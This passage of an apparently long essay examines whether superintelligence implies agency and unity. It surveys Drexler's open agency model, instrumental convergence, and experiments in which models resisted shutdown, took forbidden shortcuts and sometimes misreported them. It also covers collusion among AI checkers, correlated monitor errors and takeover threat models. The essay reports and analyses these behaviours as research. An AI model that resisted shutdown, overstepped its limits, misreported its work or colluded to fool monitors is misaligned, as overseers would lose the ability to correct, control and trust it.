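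| The machine in the classic warnings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines the systems at issue by only those properties that he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
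- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** That model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could work out what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off about as well as a human could, and would use the answer in its plans.

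Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). An APS system need not be a superintelligence, since it has to beat humans only at the tasks that matter for power. Agentic planning is also a modest requirement, since the system does not need simple or long-term objectives and may stop planning when its task ends. Even a system that can only answer questions may qualify, but a language model that writes an excellent business plan does not if it is only producing likely text, because it is not choosing its words to make the business succeed.

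Carlsmith's definition of an APS system requires planning and a model of its situation, but not persistence or goals it sets for itself. He treats the possibility that the system's objectives are bad as a separate premise with its own probability. This is a good way to set out the argument, because a critic who accepts that APS systems will exist can still dispute what their objectives will be.

### Superhuman work in bounded pieces

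Drexler's alternative, comprehensive AI services, aims at superintelligent ability without a superintelligent agent. A service does a bounded task and delivers the result. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report gives the example of a future Google Translate that would capture subtleties native speakers miss and handle puns in hundreds of languages, but would still be a translation app.

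An AI translator does only one kind of task, but developing new services is itself a service. When someone needs work that no existing service can do, AI tools help developers build one that can. The range of services could then grow until it covered nearly every task. The improvement would come from a research industry, without any single system having to rewrite itself.

Large design projects are a hard case for this model because they need long-range planning. Drexler accepts that AI design systems match the usual template for a dangerous agent, and answers that a high-level design task consists of distinct subtasks that are not agent-like. Suppose, for illustration, that a coastal city wants a tidal power station:

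1. One service turns the city's wishes into a specification that covers power, cost, deadlines and harm to fish. Officials correct it.
2. Another service proposes several hundred layouts. Its job ends when it delivers them.
3. Separate services predict the cost and output of each layout, and which ones residents would object to.
4. Officials choose a layout or send the whole set back.
5. Specialised services design the turbines, foundations and cables, each to fixed dimensions and with a limited amount of computing time.
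6. A service from a different developer searches the designs for faults.
7. Contractors build the station while monitoring services report departures from the plan, and officials decide what to change.

The plan covers years of work, but it is a document that people can read, amend or throw away. None of the services needs a goal of getting the station built. The service that designs the turbine could know far more physics than any human and still not seek money, allies or a longer life. Drexler adds that human oversight of such a project adds value, since clients generally want a say in what they pay for.

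Carlsmith gives an example of how easily this arrangement can turn into an agent. A company wants to automate its chief executive's job, so it combines several systems. One predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings, another produces plans that score well, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into jobs for other systems. Together they form an APS system that tries to raise earnings, as the company designed it to, even though no single component is trying to do so.

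The power station differs from the automated executive mainly at step 4. If officials compare the layouts themselves, the long-range goal stays with them. If they approve whatever the software ranks highest, they add little except delay, and a competitor will be tempted to do without such officials. Carlsmith expects this pressure to grow as AI gets faster. Drexler argues that competition gives companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. His argument is more convincing for a city choosing a power station once than for a trading firm that makes thousands of choices an hour.

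*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, goes further and proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would use them to answer questions, with explicit estimates of uncertainty. Researchers could use it to speed up science, including work on AI safety. It could also serve as a guardrail on other AI agents, for example by estimating the chance that a proposed action will cause harm.

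Yudkowsky and Soares's doubt about pure predictors applies to Scientist AI too, though Carlsmith notes that a predictor's plans may concern only how it uses its own resources. A more practical limit is that the guardrail protects people only from agents whose owners agree to install it.

### What training selects for

In November 2025 Drexler restated the case in an essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. *The Resource Frame*, a heavily revised version from January 2026, accepts that AI systems can and do pursue goals. Drexler's claim is about where goals come from and which ones to expect by default.

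Evolution selected whole organisms. An animal that failed to keep itself alive left no descendants, so every mental ability in animals exists because it once helped with survival or reproduction. AI training instead adjusts a model's internal settings to reduce errors on tasks, and no part of it rewards the model for continuing to exist. Developers can start a model for one job and shut it down afterwards.

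Drexler's closest comparison for AI systems is domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, often making them less fit for life in the wild. He therefore expects "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task. He worries most that companies will select systems that please people in harmful ways, as social media feeds already do.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, blames part of the confusion on the word "goal". The word covers both the fixed drives of evolved creatures, which are tied to a sense of self, and the narrow targets of software. Boudry adds that AI systems sit idle until someone asks them something. That describes a chatbot well, but an agent can keep working for weeks without another prompt if its owner leaves it running.

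Drexler's account has an important exception, which he calls mimicry. Language models learn from text written by people who want to live, get rich and win arguments, and a model may reproduce those motives when the context prompts it. Reinforcement learning and designs that store goals could also produce unwanted agency. Drexler considers these risks manageable because they come from particular choices, not from intelligence itself.

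He also claims that the burden of proof favours him, because his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he needs only one architecture that stays under control. One such architecture would show that control is possible, but it would not stop another laboratory from choosing a different design. His opponents also do not need every system to be dangerous, since one might be enough.

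### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence offers a reason for self-preservation that does not depend on evolution. A computer with the sole goal of calculating digits of pi would have a reason to avoid being turned off, even without a fear of death, because it could not calculate anything while off. More hardware would also help it achieve its goal, as would preventing changes to that goal. Bostrom concludes that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue the same few means. Drexler accepts this reasoning for systems that act on final goals and objects only to applying it to every intelligent system.

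The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts the conclusion even for agents. He points out that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, yet few set out to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail. Some defenders reply that the downsides would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is whatever an agent does not want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis gives reason not to do.

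To test the claim, Gallow randomly assigns a number to each way the world could be, representing how much the agent likes it, and asks which choices are rational more often than chance. If two acts have different expected consequences, each is rational under infinitely many possible desires, so neither is rational for every agent. But Gallow finds that an act is more likely to be rational for an agent with random desires if it leaves less to chance, preserves the agent's present desires, or leaves the agent more choices later.

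A simple case shows why later choices matter. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome, and another leads to a room where the agent can pick from n further outcomes. If its desires are random, each of the n + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. The chance that the favourite lies behind the second door is

n / (n + 1)

which is two in three for n = 2 and nine in ten for n = 9. This is a real tendency, but having more choices is not the same as having power. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology.

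The weakest part of this result is the assumption that goals are drawn at random. Gallow's model treats how much an agent likes one world as independent of how much it likes any other, but real goals have more structure. An agent that wants a thousand paperclips would probably prefer two thousand, and extra resources nearly always help with goals of that kind. Gallow has acknowledged that this assumption is the one to challenge, and asks critics which distribution they would use instead. The answer has to come from evidence about training, because developers do not pick goals at random.

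A narrower dispute is whether rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that it does not. On their view, an agent that gives up a goal and then fails to serve it is not irrational, because it no longer has that goal. The natural reply is Häggström's point about paperclips, that the agent decides while it still has the goal, and Gallow's result supports this reply.

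In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad (2026) asks what instrumental convergence implies about switching off a dangerous AI. Survival could help an agent achieve one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. The argument for catastrophe also requires agents that resist shutdown just when their actions would cause a disaster. A disaster would harm most things a trained agent might value, so Thorstad thinks a defender of the argument must add that the agent cares little about human welfare. Defenders would accept this, because they already argue separately that training may fail to instil such care, but it means that instrumental convergence alone is not enough to support the argument.

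Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, has turned the worry about shutdown into a theorem, which Thorstad examines. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability g. Or it can interfere and lower the probability to f. Let U be the value, by the agent's own standards, of what happens if nobody presses the button, and P the value if somebody does. In a simplified version, the benefit of interfering is

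[fP + (1 − f)U] − [gP + (1 − g)U] = (g − f)(U − P)

Since g is larger than f, an agent that prefers to stay on does better by interfering with the button. If it prefers to be off, it will press the button itself. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the consequences of interfering, not about the act itself.

Thorstad replies with the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting and would rather eat it than not, but drops it when asked. The dog's preference depends on whether someone has made a request. An AI could likewise prefer to continue when nobody objects and to stop when somebody does. The theorem shows that a simple desire to finish a job leads to trouble with shutdown, so developers have to train for a more complicated preference.

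### Coherence arguments

Another argument that capability leads to agency starts from the idea that a competent system would not waste resources through inconsistency. Suppose a traveller prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Berlin, and Berlin to Rome. Starting with a ticket to Berlin, the traveller pays a euro to swap it for a ticket to Paris, another to swap Paris for Rome, and a third to swap Rome for Berlin. The traveller has then spent three euros and again holds a ticket to Berlin.

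Economists have proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency rules behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. It acts as if it gave each possible outcome a value, multiplied that value by the outcome's probability, added up the results for each act, and chose the act with the highest total. Coherence arguments combine this theorem with the claim that an agent that breaks the rules is exposed to sure losses. On this reasoning, a capable AI will avoid such losses, so it will follow the rules and therefore act like an agent with a single consistent set of goals.

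In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley rejects the central step. He argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing strategies that are worse than an available alternative. Expected utility theory requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Many people can't rank a career in music against one in law, and they aren't indifferent either, because a small pay rise for one wouldn't settle the choice. An agent with preferences like these can still avoid sure losses by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

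The philosopher Adam Bales, whom Thorstad cites, is also sceptical of treating AI systems as maximisers. Well-adapted institutions survive without perfect consistency. For example, a company board that decides by majority vote can prefer plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A. An inconsistency does no harm if nobody can exploit it, and removing every inconsistency takes effort that developers could spend on more useful skills.

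A more basic problem is that expected utility can describe any behaviour. A robot that twitches at random is a perfect maximiser if we say that it values each twitch. So we cannot tell whether a system has aims in the outside world just from knowing that it maximises *something*. Carlsmith's definition excludes the twitching robot, since it is not planning anything.

Defenders reply that the critics use too strict a standard for the word "theorem", and that it is enough to show that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour will be consistent in a corresponding way. In essays collected on the AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page, Rohin Shah denies that coherence entails goal-directed behaviour, while Katja Grace argues that it still creates a force in that direction. Grace's weaker claim is plausible, since training a system to do long jobs well should remove habits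 that undo its own work. But a system can be perfectly consistent during a job and have no aims after it ends.

### From tools to agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, makes an economic argument for agency that does not depend on any theorem. It compares tool AIs, which only supply information for humans to act on, with agent AIs, which act for themselves. Branwen expects agents to outcompete tools because they will be more useful and also more intelligent, since they can learn from the results of their own actions. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Branwen observes that people want to reach their destination rather than get good advice about which route to drive. Branwen allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but thinks the pressure toward agents will always exist.

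The claim about usefulness has held up better than the claim about intelligence. A language model gains much of its ability by learning to predict a fixed body of text, and it takes no actions during that training. Developers then use further training and software to turn the predictor into an agent. A very capable tool can therefore exist first, with agency as a fairly small addition.

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect APS systems. Planning and strategic awareness are useful, they may be by-products of the most efficient training methods, and they may emerge in sophisticated systems whether or not anyone wants them. He puts most weight on usefulness, and says it would be a substantial comfort if other systems could do the same work equally well. He also warns that people have often been wrong to predict that AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task.

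Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on training. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another part of their supplement, they argue that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Their examples include an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. A system working on a week-long project will run into failed programs, missing files and unhelpful replies. Training rewards the versions that get around such obstacles, and a system trained this way can treat a person who asks it to stop as another obstacle.

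Training could produce persistence within a task in this way, but that does not yet show that the system will have goals after the task ends, or that it will treat its owners as obstacles to get around. A system can also describe how someone would pursue a terrible goal without pursuing that goal itself.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested whether reinforcement learning pushes a model steadily towards the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers had released copies saved at many points in training. They gave 16 of those copies the same 76 prompts about matters such as avoiding shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour, and another AI model judged whether each answer contained the reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts.

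The rate was 25 percent after the model learned to imitate worked examples, and 38 percent after training on pairs of better and worse answers. During reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, it peaked at 46 percent and then fell to 12 percent by the end. For a larger model in the same family, the rate started at 36 percent and ended at 22.

The result is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always leads to more power-seeking. It is weaker evidence about agents, because the researchers scored written answers rather than actions, and the training rewarded correct solutions rather than work on long projects. The height of the peak is also uncertain, because two AI judges agreed on only 55 percent of answers there, compared with 88 percent for the finished model.

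### Experiments on shutdown and shortcuts

In the best-known experiment on shutdown, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned it that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it disabled or avoided the shutdown and went on to answer more problems.

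Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials when they had not been told to allow it. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 percent of trials when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, even though developers normally put their most authoritative rules there.

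Researchers at Google DeepMind read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment and concluded, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. When they stated clearly that complying with the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad reports that it also disappeared in their tests when they told models that the shutdown would wipe them out and make way for a more capable system. If the models had valued their own survival, that information should have increased their resistance, if anything.

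The two teams disagree less than they seem to, since members of both attribute much of the behaviour to a drive to complete the task. It is unclear whether a model resists only because a shutdown would interrupt its current job, or because training has given it a general tendency to protect itself. The results fit the narrower explanation but do not rule out the broader one. Even resistance of the narrower kind could matter for a system whose job lasts for months.

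Thorstad adds that the maths problems involved no serious harm, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from a single model. Both points are fair, but the argument for catastrophe does not require most models to resist shutdown, and it is a bad sign that even one leading model usually ignored a plain instruction to allow it.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested how often models overstep in ordinary work. They built seven simulated office jobs, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget. In each, the agent could follow an official procedure or take a shortcut, such as using another team's funds without approval. They varied whether the rules forbade the shortcut, whether it was useful, how high the stakes were, and whether the official route worked. Ten models attempted every version three times, for 1,680 runs in all.

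The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 17 percent of their runs and accounted for two thirds of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. The published comparisons imply that about a fifth of the cases came from versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so the rate of actual rule-breaking was somewhat lower than 5.1 percent.

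Models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the rules forbade it and the official route worked. The number rose to 37 when the researchers blocked the official route. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. Models almost never used the shortcut when the rules allowed it but it did not help with the task, which suggests that they took it partly because it was useful.

Most of the agents that took a shortcut had tried the official route first, and some then described their actions inaccurately in their final reports. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models on blocked tasks, adding a reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18. Giving the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck reduced them by the same amount.

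These experiments give some support to a modest form of instrumental convergence. Models sometimes break rules because doing so helps with a goal, but the goal is usually one a user has just given them. The tests were also short, so they could hardly have detected a goal that lasted from one task to the next.

### Agency as a product decision

General-purpose agents were mass-market products by late 2026. Bengio and colleagues complained in 2025 that leading companies were increasingly focused on building them, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to customer demand. Drexler's argument that unified agents offer no compelling value has been a poor prediction of what people would buy.

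Developers still decide how much agency each product has. They choose whether it keeps a memory between jobs, whether it may start work without a request, which accounts it can use, and when it must ask for approval. An agent that books a trip and then stops is far less persistent than one that monitors its owner's finances all year, even if both run on the same model. Companies can reverse these decisions, but doing so becomes expensive once customers depend on the product.

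Training AI for long and difficult work is likely to produce planning within a task, and persistence is mostly a commercial choice. Goals that nobody set are different, because no company offers them as a feature. If they appear, they will be a side effect of training, and developers might not notice. Whether a highly capable agent would acquire lasting goals of its own remains an open empirical question. Agency is therefore not part of the concept of superintelligence.

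## Whether it would be one system or many

If training left a model with a lasting goal that nobody set, the danger would depend on how many other systems had the same goal, whether they could work together, and whether anything equally capable opposed them. People who warn about a single machine assume the answers to these questions, but Bostrom himself left open whether power would end up in one place or many.

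### Design, goals and command

Systems can act as one because they share a design, share goals, or take orders from the same source. Any of these can exist without the others.

AI systems can share a design, a goal or a coordinator without sharing the other two. If the buyer and seller of a house each used a copy of the same model to negotiate, one copy would try to lower the price and the other to raise it. Rival companies' models might all come to favour less human oversight without anyone directing them. A company's scheduling program could assign work to models from several developers, each pursuing only its own task.

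The number of actors depends on whether we count AI designs or the people who control the copies. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a handful of companies each run a million copies of their few smartest AIs, about ten minds will decide almost everything. He counts all the copies of one design as a single mind. Katja Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 7* that all the copies of an AI could together far outperform the rest of humanity and still not be a strategic unit if different people control them.

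The right count depends on where the copies' goals come from. If users set the goals, a million copies may have a million different goals. But a goal that nobody set would be a side effect of the training that all the copies share, so Kokotajlo's count would be closer.

Copies with identical goals can still conflict. Two misers who each want to own all the gold are rivals because they want the same thing. Similarly, copies that each want to keep themselves running may have to fight over computers, while copies that want the world to contain more paperclips can cooperate. Bostrom's point that copies could have well-aligned goals therefore applies best to goals about the world.

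### What a single system would need

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively controls major matters such as taxation and territory.

A singleton needs some unity of command or goals at the top, but it does not need a unified design. It may contain many independent agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton if nothing else could threaten it, and so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. A singleton could even form without a ruler, if all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values.

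A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A system with that advantage could create a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, though it might choose not to. A takeover by one system seems to need both the advantage and a singleton, because the system would have to overcome everyone who resists, including other AIs, and then stop people and rival systems from undoing its control later. A system without such a lead could still cause a catastrophe without taking over, for example with an attack that destroyed civilisation and the system's own computers.

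According to Grace's summary, Bostrom noted that leading technology projects have usually been a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. Whether a lead of a few months would be decisive depends on how much an AI can improve in that time.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who contributed a dissenting view to Grace's guide, expects AI to spread as most technologies do. A small group with a better technique still has to outpace the rest of the world, and it usually earns more by selling the technique than by hiding it. Christiano estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need its productivity to jump about 10,000-fold to outcompete everyone else. A company that spends $100 billion would need only a hundredfold jump.

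One reader of the guide objected that a project does not have to outproduce the world if it can defeat the world's armies or steal what others make. Another cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Other readers pointed out that epidemics had weakened the empires and that many local people had joined the invaders. An AI might win allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a human war, so the history is still not very reassuring. It suggests that a conqueror can begin without overwhelming power and gain it by exploiting divisions among the defenders.

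### The open agency model

Drexler thinks that people can get superintelligent work done without creating anything that could become a singleton. He contrasts a unitary agent, which makes its own plans and carries them out, with what he calls an open agency. In an open agency, some AI models propose plans and others criticise them. People choose a plan with the critics' help, and other systems carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline. Separate systems monitor the work and report to people, who can revise the plan.

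An open agency divides labour much as Drexler's earlier proposal, comprehensive AI services, did, but it emphasises roles, any of which a very large general model can fill. Dividing the work therefore does not require narrow systems. The same model might write a plan for a vaccine factory and later look for flaws in another model's plan.

An obvious worry is that the models will collude. A critic might notice that a factory plan secretly gives an AI control of the building, and say nothing. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler's 2025 restatement of the case, argues that collusion is fragile under conditions that developers would often want anyway:

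| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | What developers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many have to take part | Use several proposers and critics |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | One defector ruins it | Let any critic expose a bad plan |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | They have different histories or opposed aims | Reward critics for finding faults |
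| Any system can talk to any other | Messages pass through a few narrow channels | Connect only the systems that need to be connected |
| The systems deal with one another repeatedly and see what the others do | Each decision stands alone | Use fixed models that keep no memory between problems |
| All of them know these facts | They lack a shared picture of the situation | Give each system only the information its task needs |

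Suppose twenty systems must all keep quiet for a plot to succeed, and each would do so with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If they are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is 90 percent.

Having many systems does not always reduce the risk, however. Authoritarian rulers often purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a larger circle gives a rebel more people to recruit. Since a coup can succeed without everyone's support, Drexler's argument is stronger for systems that answer questions, where one honest critic can expose a lie, than for agents that run power stations or weapons, where a few could do great harm before the rest objected.

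Some of the conditions are also harder to arrange now than when Drexler first listed them. Customers want agents that remember earlier work and talk to other agents, so the systems deal with each other repeatedly and have more ways to communicate. Developers can leave these features out of a critic, but it will then understand the work it is checking somewhat less well.

### Soares's objection

In 2022 Soares objected to the services version of the proposal in a reply to an imaginary Drexler, warning that he might have misunderstood the real one. He argued that splitting a system into services either loses what is essential to intelligence, making the services too weak to matter, or leaves one service with enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem by itself.

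There is little reason to worry that an open agency would be too weak, since each role can use as capable a model as anyone can build. A component could still be dangerous. Drexler answers that the argument against collusion allows each component to be superintelligent and untrustworthy, and relies on the relations between components to keep the whole system trustworthy.

Soares also expects someone else's undivided system to improve faster and end the world while careful people are still building a divided one. Drexler would use bounded systems early to design defences and test them in simulated attacks, so that stronger systems could later plan anything "but with limited effect". This plan assumes that the defenders have a head start and use it. Drexler admits in his essay that keeping dangerous systems in check may require a degree of human coordination that is difficult to achieve.

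### Could rivals cooperate against people?

People who expect collusion argue that systems much smarter than humans could predict one another's choices well enough to cooperate without communicating, even if their goals differed. Suppose each of two AIs values controlling the future at 1 and being switched off at 0. If they were sure they could remove humanity and then tossed a coin for control, each would have an expected value of 0.5, compared with 0 if they waited for people to switch them both off.

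The sum changes if the plot might fail. If it succeeds with probability s, and failure means being switched off, joining is worth

s × 0.5

to each AI. With a one-in-ten chance of success, that is only 0.05, and a modest reward for exposing the plot would be worth more. But developers would have to know what the AI wanted in order to offer it, and the AI would have to believe that they would keep their word. Drexler's conditions work mainly by lowering s. Nobody has shown that s must stay low when the systems are far more intelligent than the people who designed the arrangement, or that it must be high.

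In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith thinks people should make sure that no single AI could ever take over without help from other AIs, and that they might succeed. But if only agents B, C and D are powerful enough to restrain agent A, all four together may be powerful enough to overcome everyone else. A group that is able to cooperate, and could take over by doing so, has what he calls a coordination version of the decisive strategic advantage.

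The conclusion does not necessarily follow, because the agents might lack a private way to coordinate, and people can also rely on non-agentic AI, ordinary security tools, and technologies that favour defence. Still, Carlsmith thinks some group of agents will probably gain this advantage eventually if development does not slow.

Agents could also disempower people without any agreement between them. A war might give many misaligned systems the same opportunity at once, or one system's visible attempt to seize power might prompt others to try before people tightened security. Cutting the links between agents would not be enough to prevent this. The risk would depend on how many of them tried within a short period, and whether people could deal with each attempt before the next.

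### Five checkers

Systems that share a design can fail together even if all of them are honest. Suppose five AI models check every action of an agent that makes payments for a company, and each misses a harmful act with probability 0.1. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss the same act is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or once in 100,000 harmful acts. If they are identical copies that see the same information, whatever fools one of them fools all of them, and they all miss one act in ten. The company is then paying for five checkers and getting the protection of one.

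A little overlap does most of the damage. Suppose the checkers behave like copies in only 1 percent of cases, perhaps because some frauds use a trick that none of them learned to recognise, and are independent in the rest. The chance that all of them miss is then

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.001

or about once in 1,000. That is a hundred times worse than full independence, and adding a sixth checker of the same sort would barely improve it.

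For two checkers there is an exact formula. If they miss with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses, both miss with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. When each checker misses one act in ten, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of 0.26 then raises the rate of joint misses from 1 percent to 3.3 percent.

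### How much the errors of real models overlap

Models from different families seem to accept the same false claims about as often as models from the same family. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. The rate of shared errors was 9.8 percent for pairs from the same family and 8.9 percent for pairs from different families. With another way of reading the verdicts, the rate was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent.

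The benefit was so small, according to the formula, because correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors. The rest came from how often each model was wrong. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so a company choosing a second checker should look at its accuracy before considering who made it.

Larger panels face similar limits. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

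k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ (phi) is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18 votes. Five of the judges were already worth 1.96 on average, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared fewer than one such failure. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 91 percent of the time. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the correct answer was set by a majority of people who often disagreed. But Kohli found that this disagreement explained only a small part of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy.

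A test with clearer right answers gave a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. Yet on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right.

That last figure matters for safety because checkers do not have to decide by majority vote. If a single alarm is enough to stop an action, one model that notices the problem can prevent the harm. But this rule also produces more false alarms. Five independent checkers that each wrongly object to 5 percent of harmless actions would together stop about 23 percent of them, and the company's staff might soon learn to ignore the alarms.

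More capable models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to make the same errors when both were more accurate overall or came from the same developer. In one extreme case, an image-processing model and the text model it was based on gave the same answer 97 percent of the time when both were wrong. If the trend continues, superintelligent models used as checkers would make fewer mistakes but share the ones that remained.

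Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If a model agrees that 61 is less than 72 and, when asked separately, that 61 is more than 72, it must have made a mistake. If a second model also accepts both statements, the two share a mistake. The check fails when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as correct answers would be.

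All of these studies gave the models the same questions and information, so they tested only part of what Drexler proposes. If one critic read the code and another read the bank records, their errors might overlap much less. But nobody in these studies was trying to fool the models. A misaligned agent that knew its checkers well could search for acts that all of them would miss, and the average overlap would then understate the danger.

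### When the whole goes wrong

Groups of systems can also cause harm that no member intends. A commenter on *The open agency model* observed that a system can drift in a bad direction even if every component is ethical, as happens when decent people overfish a lake. Even when a system has many components, outsiders can struggle to change its goals, as they notoriously do with corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies.

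*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes three kinds of failure among AI agents. Agents with the same aim may fail to coordinate, agents with different aims may fight, and agents that ought to compete may collude, for instance by keeping prices high. The report's risk factors include emergent agency, in which a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has.

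In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AGI might first appear as a patchwork of less capable agents with complementary skills. Testing each agent separately would then not show what the agents could do together. Tomašev and colleagues propose confining agents to controlled markets with transaction records, reputations and human oversight. Such a patchwork could have general ability without a common goal or central control, like the network of specialised services among the earlier test cases.

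Whether many systems are safer than one also depends on how well people can align them in training. *The polarity problem* considers a case in which each superintelligence has only a 10 percent chance of being aligned. Humanity would then have roughly a 10 percent chance of a safe outcome if there were just one. With many, about a tenth would be aligned, and those may be enough to protect humanity.

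The comparison assumes that whether one system is aligned is largely independent of whether the others are. If every developer used the same flawed training method, nearly all of the systems might be aligned, or nearly none. Even if a tenth of the systems were aligned, they would need enough power to protect anyone, and conflict between the systems could itself do enormous harm.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) treats a lasting balance between many competing and cooperating AIs as only a possibility, but it calls the main alternative highly fraught. That alternative is to slow the race and use the time to align a single dominant AI before the critical moment. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually. He also noted that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, whereas a state that fails today has neighbours who can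 overtake it or take in its people.

### Weyl's collective superintelligence

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said in a talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which can all do things no individual can. He rejects the picture of superintelligence as a separate machine and sees AI as another way to map and extend human relationships. He argues that engineers make AI dangerous when they build it apart from people, because it then lacks the feedback that keeps a larger system stable.

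Like the large company discussed earlier, these institutions fall short of superintelligence as defined here, so Weyl's examples are better evidence about unity. After the war, Toyota and other Japanese manufacturers improved their factories by giving line workers carefully chosen information about the wider process. This let thousands of people with different skills work toward the same goal without anyone understanding the whole car.

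Weyl emphasizes common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", everybody can see that the emperor is naked, but the crowd reacts only after a child laughs in public. Weyl wants institutions to build common knowledge among people because it helps them act together. Drexler wants to keep AI systems that check one another from having it, because it would help them act together too.

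## Three meanings of speed

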